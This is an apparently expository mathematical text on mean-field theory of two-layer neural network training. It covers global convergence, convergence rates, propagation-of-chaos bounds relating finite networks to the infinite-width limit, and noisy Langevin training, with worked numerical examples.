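**Convexity.** When output weights are trainable, Ψ(a, w) = a·g(w), with g(w) = E[(f_ρ(x) − y)σ(w·x)]. If g is zero everywhere, then so is Ψ, and convexity gives

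L(ρ′) ≥ L(ρ) + ∫ Ψ d(ρ′ − ρ) = L(ρ)

for every other distribution ρ′. Hence ρ is a global minimum. At any distribution that is not one, g(w) must be nonzero for some w, and an output weight of the opposite sign makes Ψ negative there.

**Homogeneity.** A neuron's contribution is proportional to its output weight, so da/dt = −g(w), and therefore

d(a²/2)/dt = −a·g(w) = −Ψ.

Wherever Ψ is negative, the output weight grows in size. This removes the stall for k = 3, because once the output weights can change, those of the specialised neurons rise from 1 to 2 and the loss goes to zero. For ReLU-type neurons the input weights grow too, and the growth is exponential. The neuron also has to stay in the region where Ψ is negative. Downhill motion keeps it there if the region's boundary is a level set of g on which the gradient never vanishes. Both papers assume that suitable level sets exist. This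 condition fails only for rather artificial functions, but it is hard to verify for an average over data.

Nobody knows in advance where the flow might get stuck, and so where the region of negative Ψ would lie, so the initial distribution must reach every such region. For sigmoid neurons, Chizat and Bach start with zero output weights and input weights spread over the whole space. For ReLU-type neurons, a sphere of starting positions that includes every direction is enough. Because the flow is continuous, it can't open a hole in such a set, and the distribution keeps its coverage at all finite times. Petit and colleagues instead require ρ₀ to give some mass to every open region, as a Gaussian does.

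**Convergence.** Suppose ρ_t settles at a distribution that is not a global minimum. From some time on, a fraction q of the neurons lies in a region where Ψ ≤ −η, for some η > 0. These neurons add at least 2ηq to the mean of a² per unit of time, so the mean grows without bound. This contradicts the assumption that ρ_t settles, so such a limit is impossible.

The argument assumes that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach expected it to, but could not rule out that it doesn't. The argument also doesn't give a useful time estimate. With η = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the guaranteed growth is 0.0002 per unit of time, and q can be far smaller in high dimension.

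The choice of activation also matters. Chizat and Bach could not define the flow in the usual weights for ReLU networks because the ReLU has a kink, so their theorem for these networks replaces each weight with a signed square. Petit and colleagues added a condition to correct a step in the original proof for bounded activations. They also extended the theorem to networks with several outputs and to smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU. One of their approaches requires the inputs to have a probability density, which excludes finite training sets. Another allows finite training sets but requires |g| to have a well-behaved local maximum.

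Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion is only about the loss. In the example with k = 3, the network reaches zero loss while half its neurons are still perpendicular to the only feature, and they then stop moving because the error is zero.

### Why finitely many neurons fail the coverage premise

A network with m neurons starts with m points, and in two or more dimensions there are always gaps between points. The region of negative Ψ may lie entirely within a gap. As an illustration, suppose it consists of the directions whose overlap with some unit vector exceeds 0.5:

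| Input dimension d | Share of random directions in the region | Expected number among 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 3,333 |
| 10 | 5.9% | 587 |
| 100 | 0.000005% | 0.0005 |

In 100 dimensions, the chance that any of 10,000 neurons starts in the region is about 1 in 2,000. The infinite network always has some mass there, and the proof relies on that mass growing.

Training can still succeed when the premise fails. The escape argument also works for a finite network if at least one neuron is in the right region, and neurons can move into that region during training. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks on a two-dimensional problem whose labels came from a four-neuron network. A network with five neurons failed to find the minimum, but networks with 10 and 100 found it. In their other synthetic problems, slightly more neurons than the minimum needed were usually enough.

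The theorem implies that if the infinite network comes within ε/2 of the minimum loss at some time t, then any finite network with large enough width m is within ε of the minimum at the same time. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the finite network stays within ε from then on. However, the proof doesn't estimate how large m must be, because it has no estimate of t, which would require a convergence rate for the limit.

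### How fast the limit converges

As of 2022, no general convergence rate was known for the plain noiseless flow. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks*, noted that existing rates relied on strong assumptions, special tasks or changes to the algorithm, such as added noise. They also pointed to a result by Stephan Wojtowytsch and Weinan E that, on the population loss, the rate must deteriorate severely with dimension for targets that are merely Lipschitz (functions with bounded slope). A good general rate therefore has to assume a smoother target or other structure.

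Low-dimensional structure is one option. Glasgow and colleagues proved that the infinite-width network learns single-index targets with information exponent 4 or more in time polynomial in d. Linear activations are another option. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) uses the fact that the flow then depends on the neurons only through their second-moment matrix, which obeys the same equation at finite and infinite width.

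The more general approach uses a Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the neurons' speed from below in terms of the remaining loss:

∫ |v|² dρ ≥ c·Lᵝ, with β ≥ 1 and a minimum loss of zero.

Since dL/dt = −∫ |v|² dρ, the loss falls exponentially if β = 1 and at least as fast as t^(−1/(β − 1)) if β > 1. Proving the inequality is the hard part. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam* (2026) assumes such an inequality and derives convergence rates for Adam, an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size.

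Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved such an inequality for ReLU networks near the solution. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with d even, and a density over directions describes the network. They assume that:

- the initial and target densities are positive in every direction and take equal values in opposite directions
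- the initial density has γ square-integrable derivatives, with γ ≥ d/2, and the target density has one more
- the initial loss is below some threshold, which the theorem does not give explicitly.

The loss then falls at least as fast as t^(−(1 + 2(γ + 1)/d)). With 100 inputs, the least smoothness allowed is 50 derivatives, which gives t^(−2.02). A rate of t^(−4) would require 149 derivatives.

Smoothness matters because fine detail in the density is slow to learn. In a simplified model on a torus, whose neurons interact as sharply as those of the two-input ReLU network, a ripple of frequency 10 in the density decays 100 times more slowly than one of frequency 1. A smooth density has little high-frequency content. The same paper proves exponential convergence without the closeness assumption only when neurons interact like electric charges, which ReLU neurons do not.

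The closeness assumption may be partly a limitation of the proof. In experiments with two inputs and 800 neurons each for student and teacher, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues saw convergence from every initialization they tried, at rates slightly better than the theorem's. But finite ReLU networks are known to have local minima that are not global, so some restriction on the initialization may be unavoidable. The exponent also matters for finite networks, because *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) can transfer the limit's low loss to a network of moderate width if the limit's loss falls faster than t⁻² and other conditions hold.

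The theorem assumes that the target density is positive in every direction, which is its most restrictive assumption for studying specialisation. This excludes any teacher with finitely many neurons, so the theorem covers only targets that have no separate features for a neuron to specialise to. Earlier local guarantees cover finite teachers but, like this theorem, require training to start close to the solution, after the neurons have largely found their features.

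## How closely a finite network follows the limit, and for how long

A theorem about the infinite network applies to a finite one only if the distance between them can be bounded at a given width and up to a given time. To get such a bound, theorists pair each neuron of the finite network with an imaginary neuron that follows the limiting dynamics.

### Coupling each neuron to a reference neuron

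Let wᵢ(t) be neuron i of a network with m neurons, and let ρ̂_t be the distribution of all m neurons at time t. Its reference neuron w̄ᵢ(t) starts at the same random point but moves as it would in the infinite network, whose distribution is ρ_t:

dwᵢ/dt = v(wᵢ; ρ̂_t),  dw̄ᵢ/dt = v(w̄ᵢ; ρ_t),  w̄ᵢ(0) = wᵢ(0).

The coupling error Δᵢ(t) = wᵢ(t) − w̄ᵢ(t) is zero at the start and grows because the two velocities differ.

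Neurons in the limit stay independent, so at every time the m reference neurons are independent samples from ρ_t. The actual neurons interact, but they are still close to independent samples if the coupling errors are small. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" is an old word for independence.

The same pairing bounds the error in the output. A network built from the reference neurons differs from the infinite one only through sampling, by about 1/m in mean square, and the coupling errors account for the rest. Glasgow and colleagues show that, with high probability, the squared output error is at most

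2C²·(average of |Δᵢ|)² + log(m)/m,

where C depends on the smoothness of the activation. For m = 10,000 the last term is 0.0009.

A bound on the average coupling error also limits how many neurons can be far from their reference neurons. If the average is 0.01, at most one neuron in ten is more than 0.1 away. The bound barely constrains the worst neuron, since in a network of 10,000 neurons, a single neuron on the opposite side of the unit sphere from its reference adds only 2/10,000 = 0.0002 to the average.

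### The classical bound

Mei and colleagues, and several later groups, bounded the coupling errors with Grönwall's inequality. This gives a squared output error of at most exp(t)/m, up to constants and powers of d. The bound is tight enough for targets with leap 1, whose learning time does not depend on d, but not for times much beyond log d.

For a single-index target with information exponent k above 2, learning takes a time of order d^((k − 2)/2), where d is the input dimension. When k = 4, this time is of order d. With 100 input dimensions, a factor exponential in time is then roughly exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³, and the width has to exceed it.

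This worst-case bound assumes that every neuron is always as sensitive as the most sensitive one, and that every influence of one neuron on another increases the error. Neither assumption is realistic, and early results for very wide networks suggested that the bound overestimates the true error.

### Fluctuations as the width goes to infinity

*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proved a central limit theorem for two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, as the numbers of neurons and training steps grow together. The difference between ρ̂_t and ρ_t, multiplied by √m, approaches a random process that solves a linear equation. At m = 10,000, the typical deviation is therefore 0.01 times a factor that depends on the training time.

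Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, answered it for gradient flow on a finite training set. Under assumptions about how the limit converges, the factor stays bounded. They compared the long-run error with the error of drawing m fresh neurons from the final distribution ρ_∞, which in mean square is

(1/m)·(∫ |φ(ω)|² dρ_∞(ω) − |f_∞|²),

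where |·|² is the mean square over the training inputs. If the limit fits the training data exactly, the result is stronger: m times the squared error goes to zero. Training then removes the sampling error that the random start put in, because both networks end up giving the correct labels.

This is far better than exp(t)/m, but in the theorem m goes to infinity at a fixed time, and t increases only afterwards. Suppose the squared error were exp(t)/m². Multiplied by m, it would go to zero at every fixed time as m grows, but at m = 10,000 the squared error itself would pass 1 at t = 18.4. So we can't use a result of this kind to determine how wide a network must be to stay close to the limit until a given time.

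Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extended the theory by proving that outputs, losses and other smooth functions of the distribution of neurons also have Gaussian fluctuations of size 1/√m, in many cases with an explicit formula for the variance. The fraction of neurons with an overlap above 0.9 is not smooth, because it jumps whenever a neuron crosses the threshold, so applying the theorem to specialisation would require a smoothed count.

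They also give a local test for whether one set of measurements determines another quantity. Every small change to the distribution that preserves the measurements must also preserve the quantity. By this test, the outputs of a network with quadratic activation don't determine the overlaps, because a small rotation of the neurons changes the overlaps without changing the output.

### The error equation

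To get a bound at finite width, Glasgow and colleagues looked at how the coupling errors evolve. Their neurons have smooth activations and move on the unit sphere, with fixed output weights. Four changes turn the velocity of a reference neuron into that of the actual one:

1. Replace the infinite population by the m reference neurons. The velocity changes by a sampling error of about 1/√m.
2. Move the other neurons from their reference positions to their actual ones. This adds −(1/m) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ.
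3. Move neuron i itself. This adds DᵢΔᵢ.
4. Replace the population loss by an average over n training examples, which costs about 1/√n.

If one leaves out terms quadratic in the errors, the sum is

dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + εᵢ,

with a source εᵢ of order 1/√m + 1/√n, up to factors of d.

The matrix Dᵢ, called the local Hessian, is the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position, which equals minus the curvature of the landscape Ψ. It amplifies the error where Ψ curves downwards and shrinks it where Ψ curves upwards.

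The matrices Hᵢⱼ describe the interaction. Apart from a projection onto the sphere, Hᵢⱼ = E[σ′(w̄ᵢ·x) σ′(w̄ⱼ·x) x xᵀ]. To see what they do, note that errors Δⱼ change the network's output at x by about

g(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(w̄ⱼ·x) (x·Δⱼ).

Multiplying out the square gives (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢᵀHᵢⱼΔⱼ = E[g(x)²], which is never negative, so the interaction is positive semi-definite. If the interaction acted alone, the mean of |Δᵢ|² would fall at rate 2E[g(x)²]. It damps errors that together change the output, but not errors whose effects cancel.

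### How far a neuron amplifies its own error

If we ignore the interaction, a neuron's overlap r with the target direction grows as dr/dt = rᵏ⁻¹. The derivative of this speed with respect to r is (k − 1)rᵏ⁻², which is (k − 1)/r times the speed. A neuron can therefore be very sensitive to small errors only while it is moving fast, and a fast neuron soon leaves the sensitive region. Glasgow and colleagues call this self-concordance, after a similar property in optimisation.

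A small error e in the overlap obeys de/dt = (k − 1)rᵏ⁻²e. Dividing by the growth law gives de/e = (k − 1) dr/r, so between overlaps r₀ and r₁ the error grows by the factor

(r₁/r₀)ᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 4 and d = 100, a typical neuron starts at r₀ = 0.1 and needs 48 units of time to reach 0.5. Its error grows by a factor of 5³ = 125 over that time. Grönwall's inequality with the largest sensitivity along the way, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, would give a bound of exp(0.75 × 48) = exp(36), or about 4 × 10¹⁵, on the same factor.

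A neuron with a tiny initial overlap amplifies very little in 48 units of time, even though r₀ is in the denominator. Starting from r₀ = 0.001, it would need about 500,000 units to reach 0.5, so in 48 units it barely moves.

This argument fails for the easier exponent 2. The growth law is then dr/dt = r, and the sensitivity stays at 1 however slowly the neuron moves. A few neurons start so close to r = 0 that they stay near it throughout a long run, while their errors grow exponentially. Glasgow and colleagues therefore restrict their application to exponents above 2, although they expect that a refined argument could also handle 2.

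### How errors could pass from neuron to neuron

Once the interaction is included, a polynomial bound for each neuron is no longer enough. For exponents above 2, neurons leave the starting region at very different times. A neuron that leaves early amplifies its error and, through the H term, disturbs one that has yet to leave. The second neuron later amplifies this disturbance and passes it on. Suppose ten groups of neurons leave in turn, and each amplifies the error 125-fold and passes a tenth of it to the next. The total growth is 12.5¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁰, even though no single neuron amplifies an error by more than a factor of 125.

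Two facts counteract this in the single-index problem. First, neurons not yet aligned with the target have scattered directions, and two neurons with overlap s interact with a strength of order sᵏ⁻¹. With d = 100 and k = 4, a typical overlap is about 0.1, so the interaction is about 0.1³ = 0.001, which roughly cancels the greatest possible amplification, (1/0.1)³ = 1,000. Second, neurons depart at times spread over the whole training time T, so only a fraction of about 1/T is in mid-passage at any moment. On average, an error at one neuron therefore affects the neurons still in passage with a strength of order 1/T, as the proof requires.

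Near the target the neurons crowd together and the interaction is strong, so there the proof has to use its damping. The obvious way is to track the average of |Δᵢ|, but this average can rise. Take 10,000 neurons gathered around a single teacher neuron, where the interaction subtracts the mean error from everyone. Let 1,000 of them have the error u and the rest none:

| | At the start | After the interaction has acted |
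|---|---|---|
| Error of the 1,000 neurons | u | 0.9u |
| Error of the other 9,000 | 0 | −0.1u |
| Average of \|Δᵢ\| | 0.10\|u\| | 0.18\|u\| |
| Average of \|Δᵢ\|² | 0.10\|u\|² | 0.09\|u\|² |
| Average of \|Δᵢ\| plus size of the average error | 0.20\|u\| | 0.18\|u\| |

The mean square does fall, but a few neurons with very large errors can dominate it, and in this problem there are such neurons. Glasgow and colleagues instead use the quantity in the last row, adding a penalty for errors that the neurons share. With several teacher neurons, the penalty has one part for each separate way in which shared errors affect the output. Call the result Φ. They prove that

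dΦ/dt ≤ −c√L·Φ + (C/T)·∫₀ᵗ Φ(s) ds + source,

where L is the limit's loss and c measures how strongly Ψ curves upwards around the teacher neurons. The integral contains the errors handed on from earlier times. Without the first term, Φ could grow like exp(√(CT)), which for C = 1 and T = 10,000 is again exp(100). The upward curvature near the teachers is therefore essential to this proof.

### The theorem of 2025 and its conditions

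Besides a smooth activation and inputs without heavy tails, the theorem of Glasgow and colleagues assumes the following:

- All weight vectors stay on the unit sphere, and the output weights do not train.
- Within some fixed distance of each teacher neuron, Ψ curves upwards in every direction, with a strength at least proportional to √L. This is local strong convexity.
- Each neuron amplifies errors by at most a polynomial in d and T, and the average strength with which errors pass to neurons still far from the teachers is of order 1/T. This is the stability condition.
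- For any two teacher neurons, some rotation carries one to the other and leaves the teacher network, the inputs and the initial distribution unchanged.
- The teacher has finitely many neurons, and their number does not grow with d. (For polynomial activations the number may grow, as long as they lie in a subspace of fixed dimension.)

Then, with high probability, the average coupling error at every time up to T is at most a polynomial in d and T divided by the smaller of √m and √n.

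The symmetry condition holds for any two teacher neurons, any number of perpendicular ones, and a ring of evenly spaced ones, but not for six in random directions. Glasgow and colleagues think the condition is an artifact of their method. Local strong convexity is a more serious restriction. It rules out teachers spread over a continuous set of directions, as well as targets whose shape differs from the student's activation, as is usual in practice.

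The result can be false if the activation is homogeneous and the weights can leave the sphere and grow. With k = 4 and d = 10,000, fewer than one neuron in 10²² starts with an overlap of 0.1, ten times the typical value. The infinite network always contains some of these neurons, and the exponential growth of their weights makes up for their rarity. The limit can therefore learn the target in a time of order √d = 100. A network of any practical size has no such neuron, so it needs a time of order d = 10,000. The same gap can appear if the output weights train without a bound. This is awkward because the Chizat–Bach theorem relies on that kind of growth.

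### Single-index targets: the width in the theorem and in the simulations

The theorem leaves its conditions for others to check, and Glasgow and colleagues carried out the check for one family of problems. Inputs are Gaussian, the target is σ(u·x), possibly with noise in the labels, and the student uses the same σ. This σ is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and information exponent k of at least 4. (Evenness rules out the stall that occurs for k = 3.) If

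m ≥ d¹³ᵏ and n ≥ d¹¹ᵏ,

the finite network reaches any fixed loss in the same time as the limit, up to a constant factor in the loss, once d is large enough. The authors know of no earlier guarantee of this kind, with polynomial width over a polynomial length of training, for two-layer mean-field networks.

The powers are so large that for d = 32 and k = 4, the theorem requires a width of 32⁵² = 2²⁶⁰, about 2 × 10⁷⁸, and 2²²⁰ examples. With every constant set to 1, the old exponential bound would require only exp(32), or about 8 × 10¹³, neurons, and the polynomial does not become the smaller of the two until d is near 300. The theorem shows that polynomial growth with d is enough, but the specific power comes from a chain of worst-case bounds, including the tenth power of the largest amplification and the sixth power of the training time.

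Glasgow and colleagues simulated networks with 4,096 (2¹²) to 32,768 (2¹⁵) neurons. They used a network with 65,536 (2¹⁶) neurons to approximate the infinite-width limit, which can't be simulated directly. Each smaller network started with a subset of this network's neurons and trained on the same examples in the same order, so the researchers could directly measure the distance between a neuron and its counterpart.

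Experiments on six problems with d = 32 or 64 were meant to find one in which propagation of chaos fails, but they did not. One problem, He₄ with a matching student, meets all the conditions. Each of the others broke at least one checkable condition or left one in doubt. These included a target that did not match the student's activation, a teacher spread over a circle, six random teacher neurons and the product of four ±1 inputs. In every case the squared output error fell at least as fast as 1/m, starting from the smallest width, and it declined almost steadily during training. The square of the average coupling error also fell like 1/m, but the coupling error grew over time, roughly in proportion to t.

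This is good evidence that the conditions are stronger than necessary, but weaker evidence about the dependence on d, because each problem had a single input dimension. Using a finite reference network in place of the limit also understates the error of the widest networks. A network that shares half of its neurons with the reference has a squared sampling error of 1/m − 1/(2m), half of what it would be against an infinite network, so part of any decline faster than 1/m is due to the choice of reference.

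### Outputs that stay close for all time

The 2025 theorem covers training only until the loss reaches a fixed level, so it leaves out the final stretch, in which the loss goes to zero. Its constants also grow exponentially as that level is lowered. Glasgow and Bruna cover the final stretch with a different condition, on how fast the limit learns. They don't need local strong convexity, symmetry or added noise, which are the usual ways to make such bounds hold over long training times.

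Their starting point, which Chen and colleagues had also used, is that the curvature of Ψ vanishes along with the loss. The landscape is Ψ(w) = E[(f(x) − y)σ(w·x)], so its second derivatives are averages of the remaining error f − y against something bounded, and they are at most C√L. Neurons therefore amplify errors by at most

exp(C·∫₀^∞ √L(t) dt).

When the loss L decays as a power of t, the bound on the amplification stays finite only if L falls faster than t⁻². For example, if L = (1 + t)⁻⁴, the integral of √L over all time is 1 and the amplification never exceeds exp(C). If L = (1 + t)⁻², the integral up to time t is log(1 + t), and the bound (1 + t)^C grows indefinitely.

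Bounded amplification is not quite enough, because the source keeps adding error. The argument so far gives a coupling error of about t/√m, which still grows with time. Glasgow and Bruna explain with a small example why the output does not suffer. Consider a single direction in which the neurons can move together. Let X be their error in this direction, λ the strength of the damping, and ε√λ the source:

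dX/dt = −λX + ε√λ,  X(0) = 0.

The solution is X(t) = (ε/√λ)(1 − exp(−λt)). An error X changes the output by √λ·X, so the squared output error is λX² = ε²(1 − exp(−λt))², which never exceeds ε². For ε = 0.01:

| Damping λ | Time scale 1/λ | Final neuron error ε/√λ | Final squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
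| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |

The source term contains √λ because sampling error affects the neurons only through the output. When a movement of the neurons hardly changes the output, gradient flow barely corrects it, but also pushes only weakly in the wrong direction. The neurons drift far in such directions, with little effect on the output.

The neuron error is finite for any fixed λ but grows without bound as λ tends to zero, so a system with infinitely many directions whose λ tend to zero can drift without limit. Glasgow and Bruna expect such directions when the target comes from a continuous distribution of neurons. On the unit sphere no error can exceed 2, so drift there means that a neuron no longer stays close to its reference neuron.

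The real error equation also contains quadratic terms, which the proof controls only up to a time of about m^(1/6). After that, the proof relies on the fact that gradient flow never raises the loss. For example, if m = 10⁶ and the limit's loss is t⁻⁶, then at t = m^(1/6) = 10 the limit's loss is 10⁻⁶ = 1/m. If the finite network is still close to the limit at that time, its loss is of the same order. From then on, both outputs stay near the target, and therefore near each other, however the individual neurons move.

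If the limit's loss falls like t⁻ᶜ with c > 2, after an initial search phase of length B, the squared output error at all times is, up to logarithms, at most

(A·d/m)^(min(c, 6)/6), with A = exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))).

With c = 6 or more, the bound shrinks at the ideal rate 1/m, and with c = 3 it shrinks as 1/√m. A bound still holds at c = 2, with a smaller power of 1/m. Similar bounds hold for finite training sets and finite step sizes. By comparison, the long-run result of Chen and colleagues required a loss of order t⁻⁴, and its constant depends on the smallest nonzero damping λ, which may shrink with d.

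The theorem's usefulness depends on the factor A. For exponent 2, the search phase takes a time of order log d, which makes A a power of d. For exponent 4, it takes a time of order d, which makes A exponential in d again. The 2026 theorem therefore does not replace the 2025 theorem on the hard targets for which the earlier one was designed. Even in an easy case, with C = B = 1 and c = 6, A is exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The local convergence rates that Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved for ReLU networks only just pass the threshold at the lowest permitted smoothness. In 100 dimensions they give c = 2.02, so c/(c − 2) = 101 and A is at least exp(2,040). Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover those networks, because it assumes a smooth activation.

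Glasgow and Bruna's experiments test the condition on the speed of learning, and do not compare finite networks with the limit. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons on four targets of differing smoothness, each depending on one input coordinate, and tracked the integral of √L up to time 512. With d = 128 the integral levelled off for all four targets, while with d = 2 it levelled off for all but the roughest, for which it kept growing. They also solved the equation for ρ_t on a grid. The loss decayed fast enough for smooth target densities but not for a singular one, although the limit still converged to zero loss. They also note that empirical scaling laws, which describe how the loss of large models falls with training, suggest slower decay than t⁻² on many tasks.

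### Neuron positions and outputs

The two theorems give different guarantees about specialisation. The 2025 theorem bounds the average distance between neurons and their reference neurons (the coupling error). If 90% of the reference neurons have an overlap above 0.95 with a teacher neuron, and the average coupling error is 0.001, then at most 2% of the actual neurons are more than 0.05 from their reference neurons, so at least 88% have an overlap above 0.9. The same percentages apply at every large width, but the theorem does not guarantee this overlap for every neuron.

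The 2026 result bounds the output for all time. Its proof also gives a bound for each neuron, of order at most t²/√m, but only up to time m^(1/6) and with constants as large as those above. After that, the neurons may drift in directions to which the output is insensitive.

A bound on the output does imply one on positions over a limited time. Glasgow and colleagues show that the average coupling error is at most of the order of

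(largest amplification) × t × (largest output error so far + sampling error),

provided the last factor is small enough. With an amplification of 1,000 and t = 100, as for exponent 4 in 100 dimensions, the output error would have to be below 10⁻⁷ to place neurons within 0.01 on average. The coupling errors in the simulations grew more slowly than this formula allows.

In special cases, a small output error is enough to show that most neurons align with the target direction. Suppose all output weights equal 1, the activation is the normalised polynomial h₄, and the target is h₄(u·x). If r is a neuron's overlap with u and M is the average of r⁴ over the neurons, the mean squared error is at least (1 − M)². An error of 0.01 therefore implies M ≥ 0.9, so at least 80% of the neurons have r⁴ ≥ 0.5, which means an overlap above 0.84 in size. The argument needs the fixed output weights, because otherwise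 a few neurons could produce the whole output.

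## Training with added noise

Adding random noise to the weights at every step solves two problems with the noiseless flow. Neurons can no longer stay forever at a point where the gradient vanishes, and finite-width errors stop building up because the noise keeps erasing the effect of earlier steps. However, training with noise usually takes a very long time.

### Mean-field Langevin dynamics

In each step of noisy gradient descent, a neuron moves down its landscape Ψ, shrinks slightly towards zero and receives an independent Gaussian kick. With time rescaled by m as before, and step size ε, the update is

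ω ← ω − ε(∇Ψ(ω) + 2λbω) + √(2λε)·ξ,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. The number λ sets the strength of the noise and goes by the name of temperature, and b sets the weight decay. As ε goes to zero and m to infinity, this becomes mean-field Langevin dynamics, whose continuity equation has an extra diffusion term:

∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇(Ψ + λb|ω|²)) + λΔρ.

Since Δρ = div(ρ∇log ρ), the noise acts on the distribution like an additional slope λ log ρ, which drives neurons from crowded regions into empty ones. The dynamics therefore still minimise something, namely

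F(ρ) = L(ρ) + λb ∫|ω|² dρ + λ ∫ρ log ρ dω.

The last integral is the negative entropy. The last two terms equal λ·KL(ρ|g) plus a constant. Here g is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2b) per weight, and KL(ρ|g) = ∫ρ log(ρ/g) dω is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if ρ = g. Noisy training therefore balances reducing the loss against keeping ρ close to a fixed Gaussian.

Because the loss is convex in ρ and the entropy term strictly so, F has a single minimiser ρ\*, and it satisfies

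ρ\*(ω) ∝ exp(−Ψ(ω; ρ\*)/λ − b|ω|²).

This density is positive everywhere, so the coverage premise of the Chizat–Bach theorem is no longer needed. The stall for k = 3 no longer matters either, because neurons perpendicular to the target direction diffuse to positive overlaps, where the gradient moves them toward it.

### The logarithmic Sobolev inequality

Let π_t be the distribution in which the neurons would settle if the landscape froze at time t, so that π_t ∝ exp(−Ψ(ω; ρ_t)/λ − b|ω|²). A neuron's velocity is then −λ∇log(ρ_t/π_t), with the noise counted as a slope, and F falls at the rate

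dF/dt = −λ² ∫|∇log(ρ_t/π_t)|² dρ_t.

A distribution π satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant c > 0 if, for every ρ,

KL(ρ|π) ≤ (1/2c) ∫|∇log(ρ/π)|² dρ.

If ρ is far from π, the inequality implies that log(ρ/π) is steep where there are neurons, so F falls quickly. The constant is small when π has two separate peaks. A ρ with the wrong share of neurons in each peak has a ratio ρ/π that is flat within both peaks and changes only in the gap between them, where there are hardly any neurons.

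Convexity supplies the other ingredient, F(ρ_t) − F(ρ\*) ≤ λ·KL(ρ_t|π_t). Putting the two together gives dF/dt ≤ −2cλ(F(ρ_t) − F(ρ\*)), and so

F(ρ_t) − F(ρ\*) ≤ exp(−2cλt)·(F(ρ₀) − F(ρ\*)).

Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Taiji Suzuki proved this exponential convergence in 2022, as did Lénaïc Chizat.

### Finite width at all times

In *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022), Fan Chen, Zhenjie Ren and Songbo Wang extended the result to finitely many neurons. The finite network's objective per neuron ends up within a constant times λ/(cm) of F(ρ\*), and this error does not grow with time. Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved the counterpart for finite step sizes. Without noise, Glasgow and Bruna had to derive uniformity in time from how fast the limit learns. In *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (2023), Chen, Lin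 and colleagues covered training with momentum.

The weak point of these bounds was the constant c in the denominator. Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, removed it at equilibrium, and a short argument for the squared loss shows why this is possible. If m neurons are drawn independently from ρ\*, their entropy and weight decay match those of the limit exactly, but the loss is higher because the output of a random finite network fluctuates. The excess is half the variance of the output, which is at most R²/(2m) if a neuron's mean squared output is at most R². The finite network's equilibrium minimises the same objective over all joint distributions of m neurons, so its objective value is no higher than that of the independent draws.

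Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, then proved a bound for the whole course of training,

excess of the finite network at time t ≤ B/m + exp(−2cλt)·(initial excess),

where B does not depend on c, which here is the constant for one neuron's distribution given the others. Two qualifications matter in practice. With a finite step size there is a further error term that has c in its denominator, so the steps must shrink along with c. And the bound on the squared error of the output, as opposed to the objective, falls only like 1/√m. As a check, they trained networks to separate two concentric circles and on a regression task, averaged the outputs of several of them, and found that the result approached that of a very wide network as they increased the width or the number of networks.

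Most of this theory also requires bounded neurons. If the output weights train freely, Ψ is unbounded, so earlier work fixed them or passed them through a bounded function such as tanh. Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, instead let the output weights adjust instantly to their best values and showed that the problem for the input weights remains convex. For a single-index target, the alignment between the target and the kernel defined by the hidden neurons rose from at most order 1/√d to order 1. This shows that the network as a whole learns features, but not how many neurons are responsible.

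### The cost of low noise

If |Ψ| never exceeds H, a standard estimate gives c ≥ b·exp(−4H/λ). Setting H, b, R and the other constants to 1 shows what the theorems then require:

| Noise λ | Bound on c | Time for the excess to fall by a factor e | Width for an error of 0.01, 2022 bound | Width for an error of 0.01, 2024 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 27 | 5,460 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00034 | 2,981 | 149,000 | 50 |
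| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 50 |

The recent work no longer requires exponential width, but it still requires exponential training time. Part of that time comes from the dynamics themselves rather than from the proofs. A neuron needs an unlikely run of random kicks to cross a barrier of height h, which takes time of order exp(h/λ). Nitanda and colleagues regard this slowdown as unavoidable in general.

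High noise prevents neurons from specialising. In 100 dimensions, a random direction is less likely to have an overlap near 0.9 with a given feature than an overlap near 0, by a factor of about exp(80). For neurons of fixed length to lie near the feature as often as at overlaps near 0, Ψ must be lower near the feature by about 80λ. If Ψ is only 1 lower there, λ can be at most about 1/80, or about 1/160 in 200 dimensions. The noise must therefore fall in proportion to 1/d, which makes the guaranteed training time grow exponentially in d.

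### Sparse parity

In the k-sparse parity problem, each input has d coordinates with random signs, and the label is the product of k of those signs. For k = 2 this is the XOR problem. Any k − 1 coordinates are useless for predicting the label. Kernel methods, including lazy networks, need on the order of dᵏ examples.

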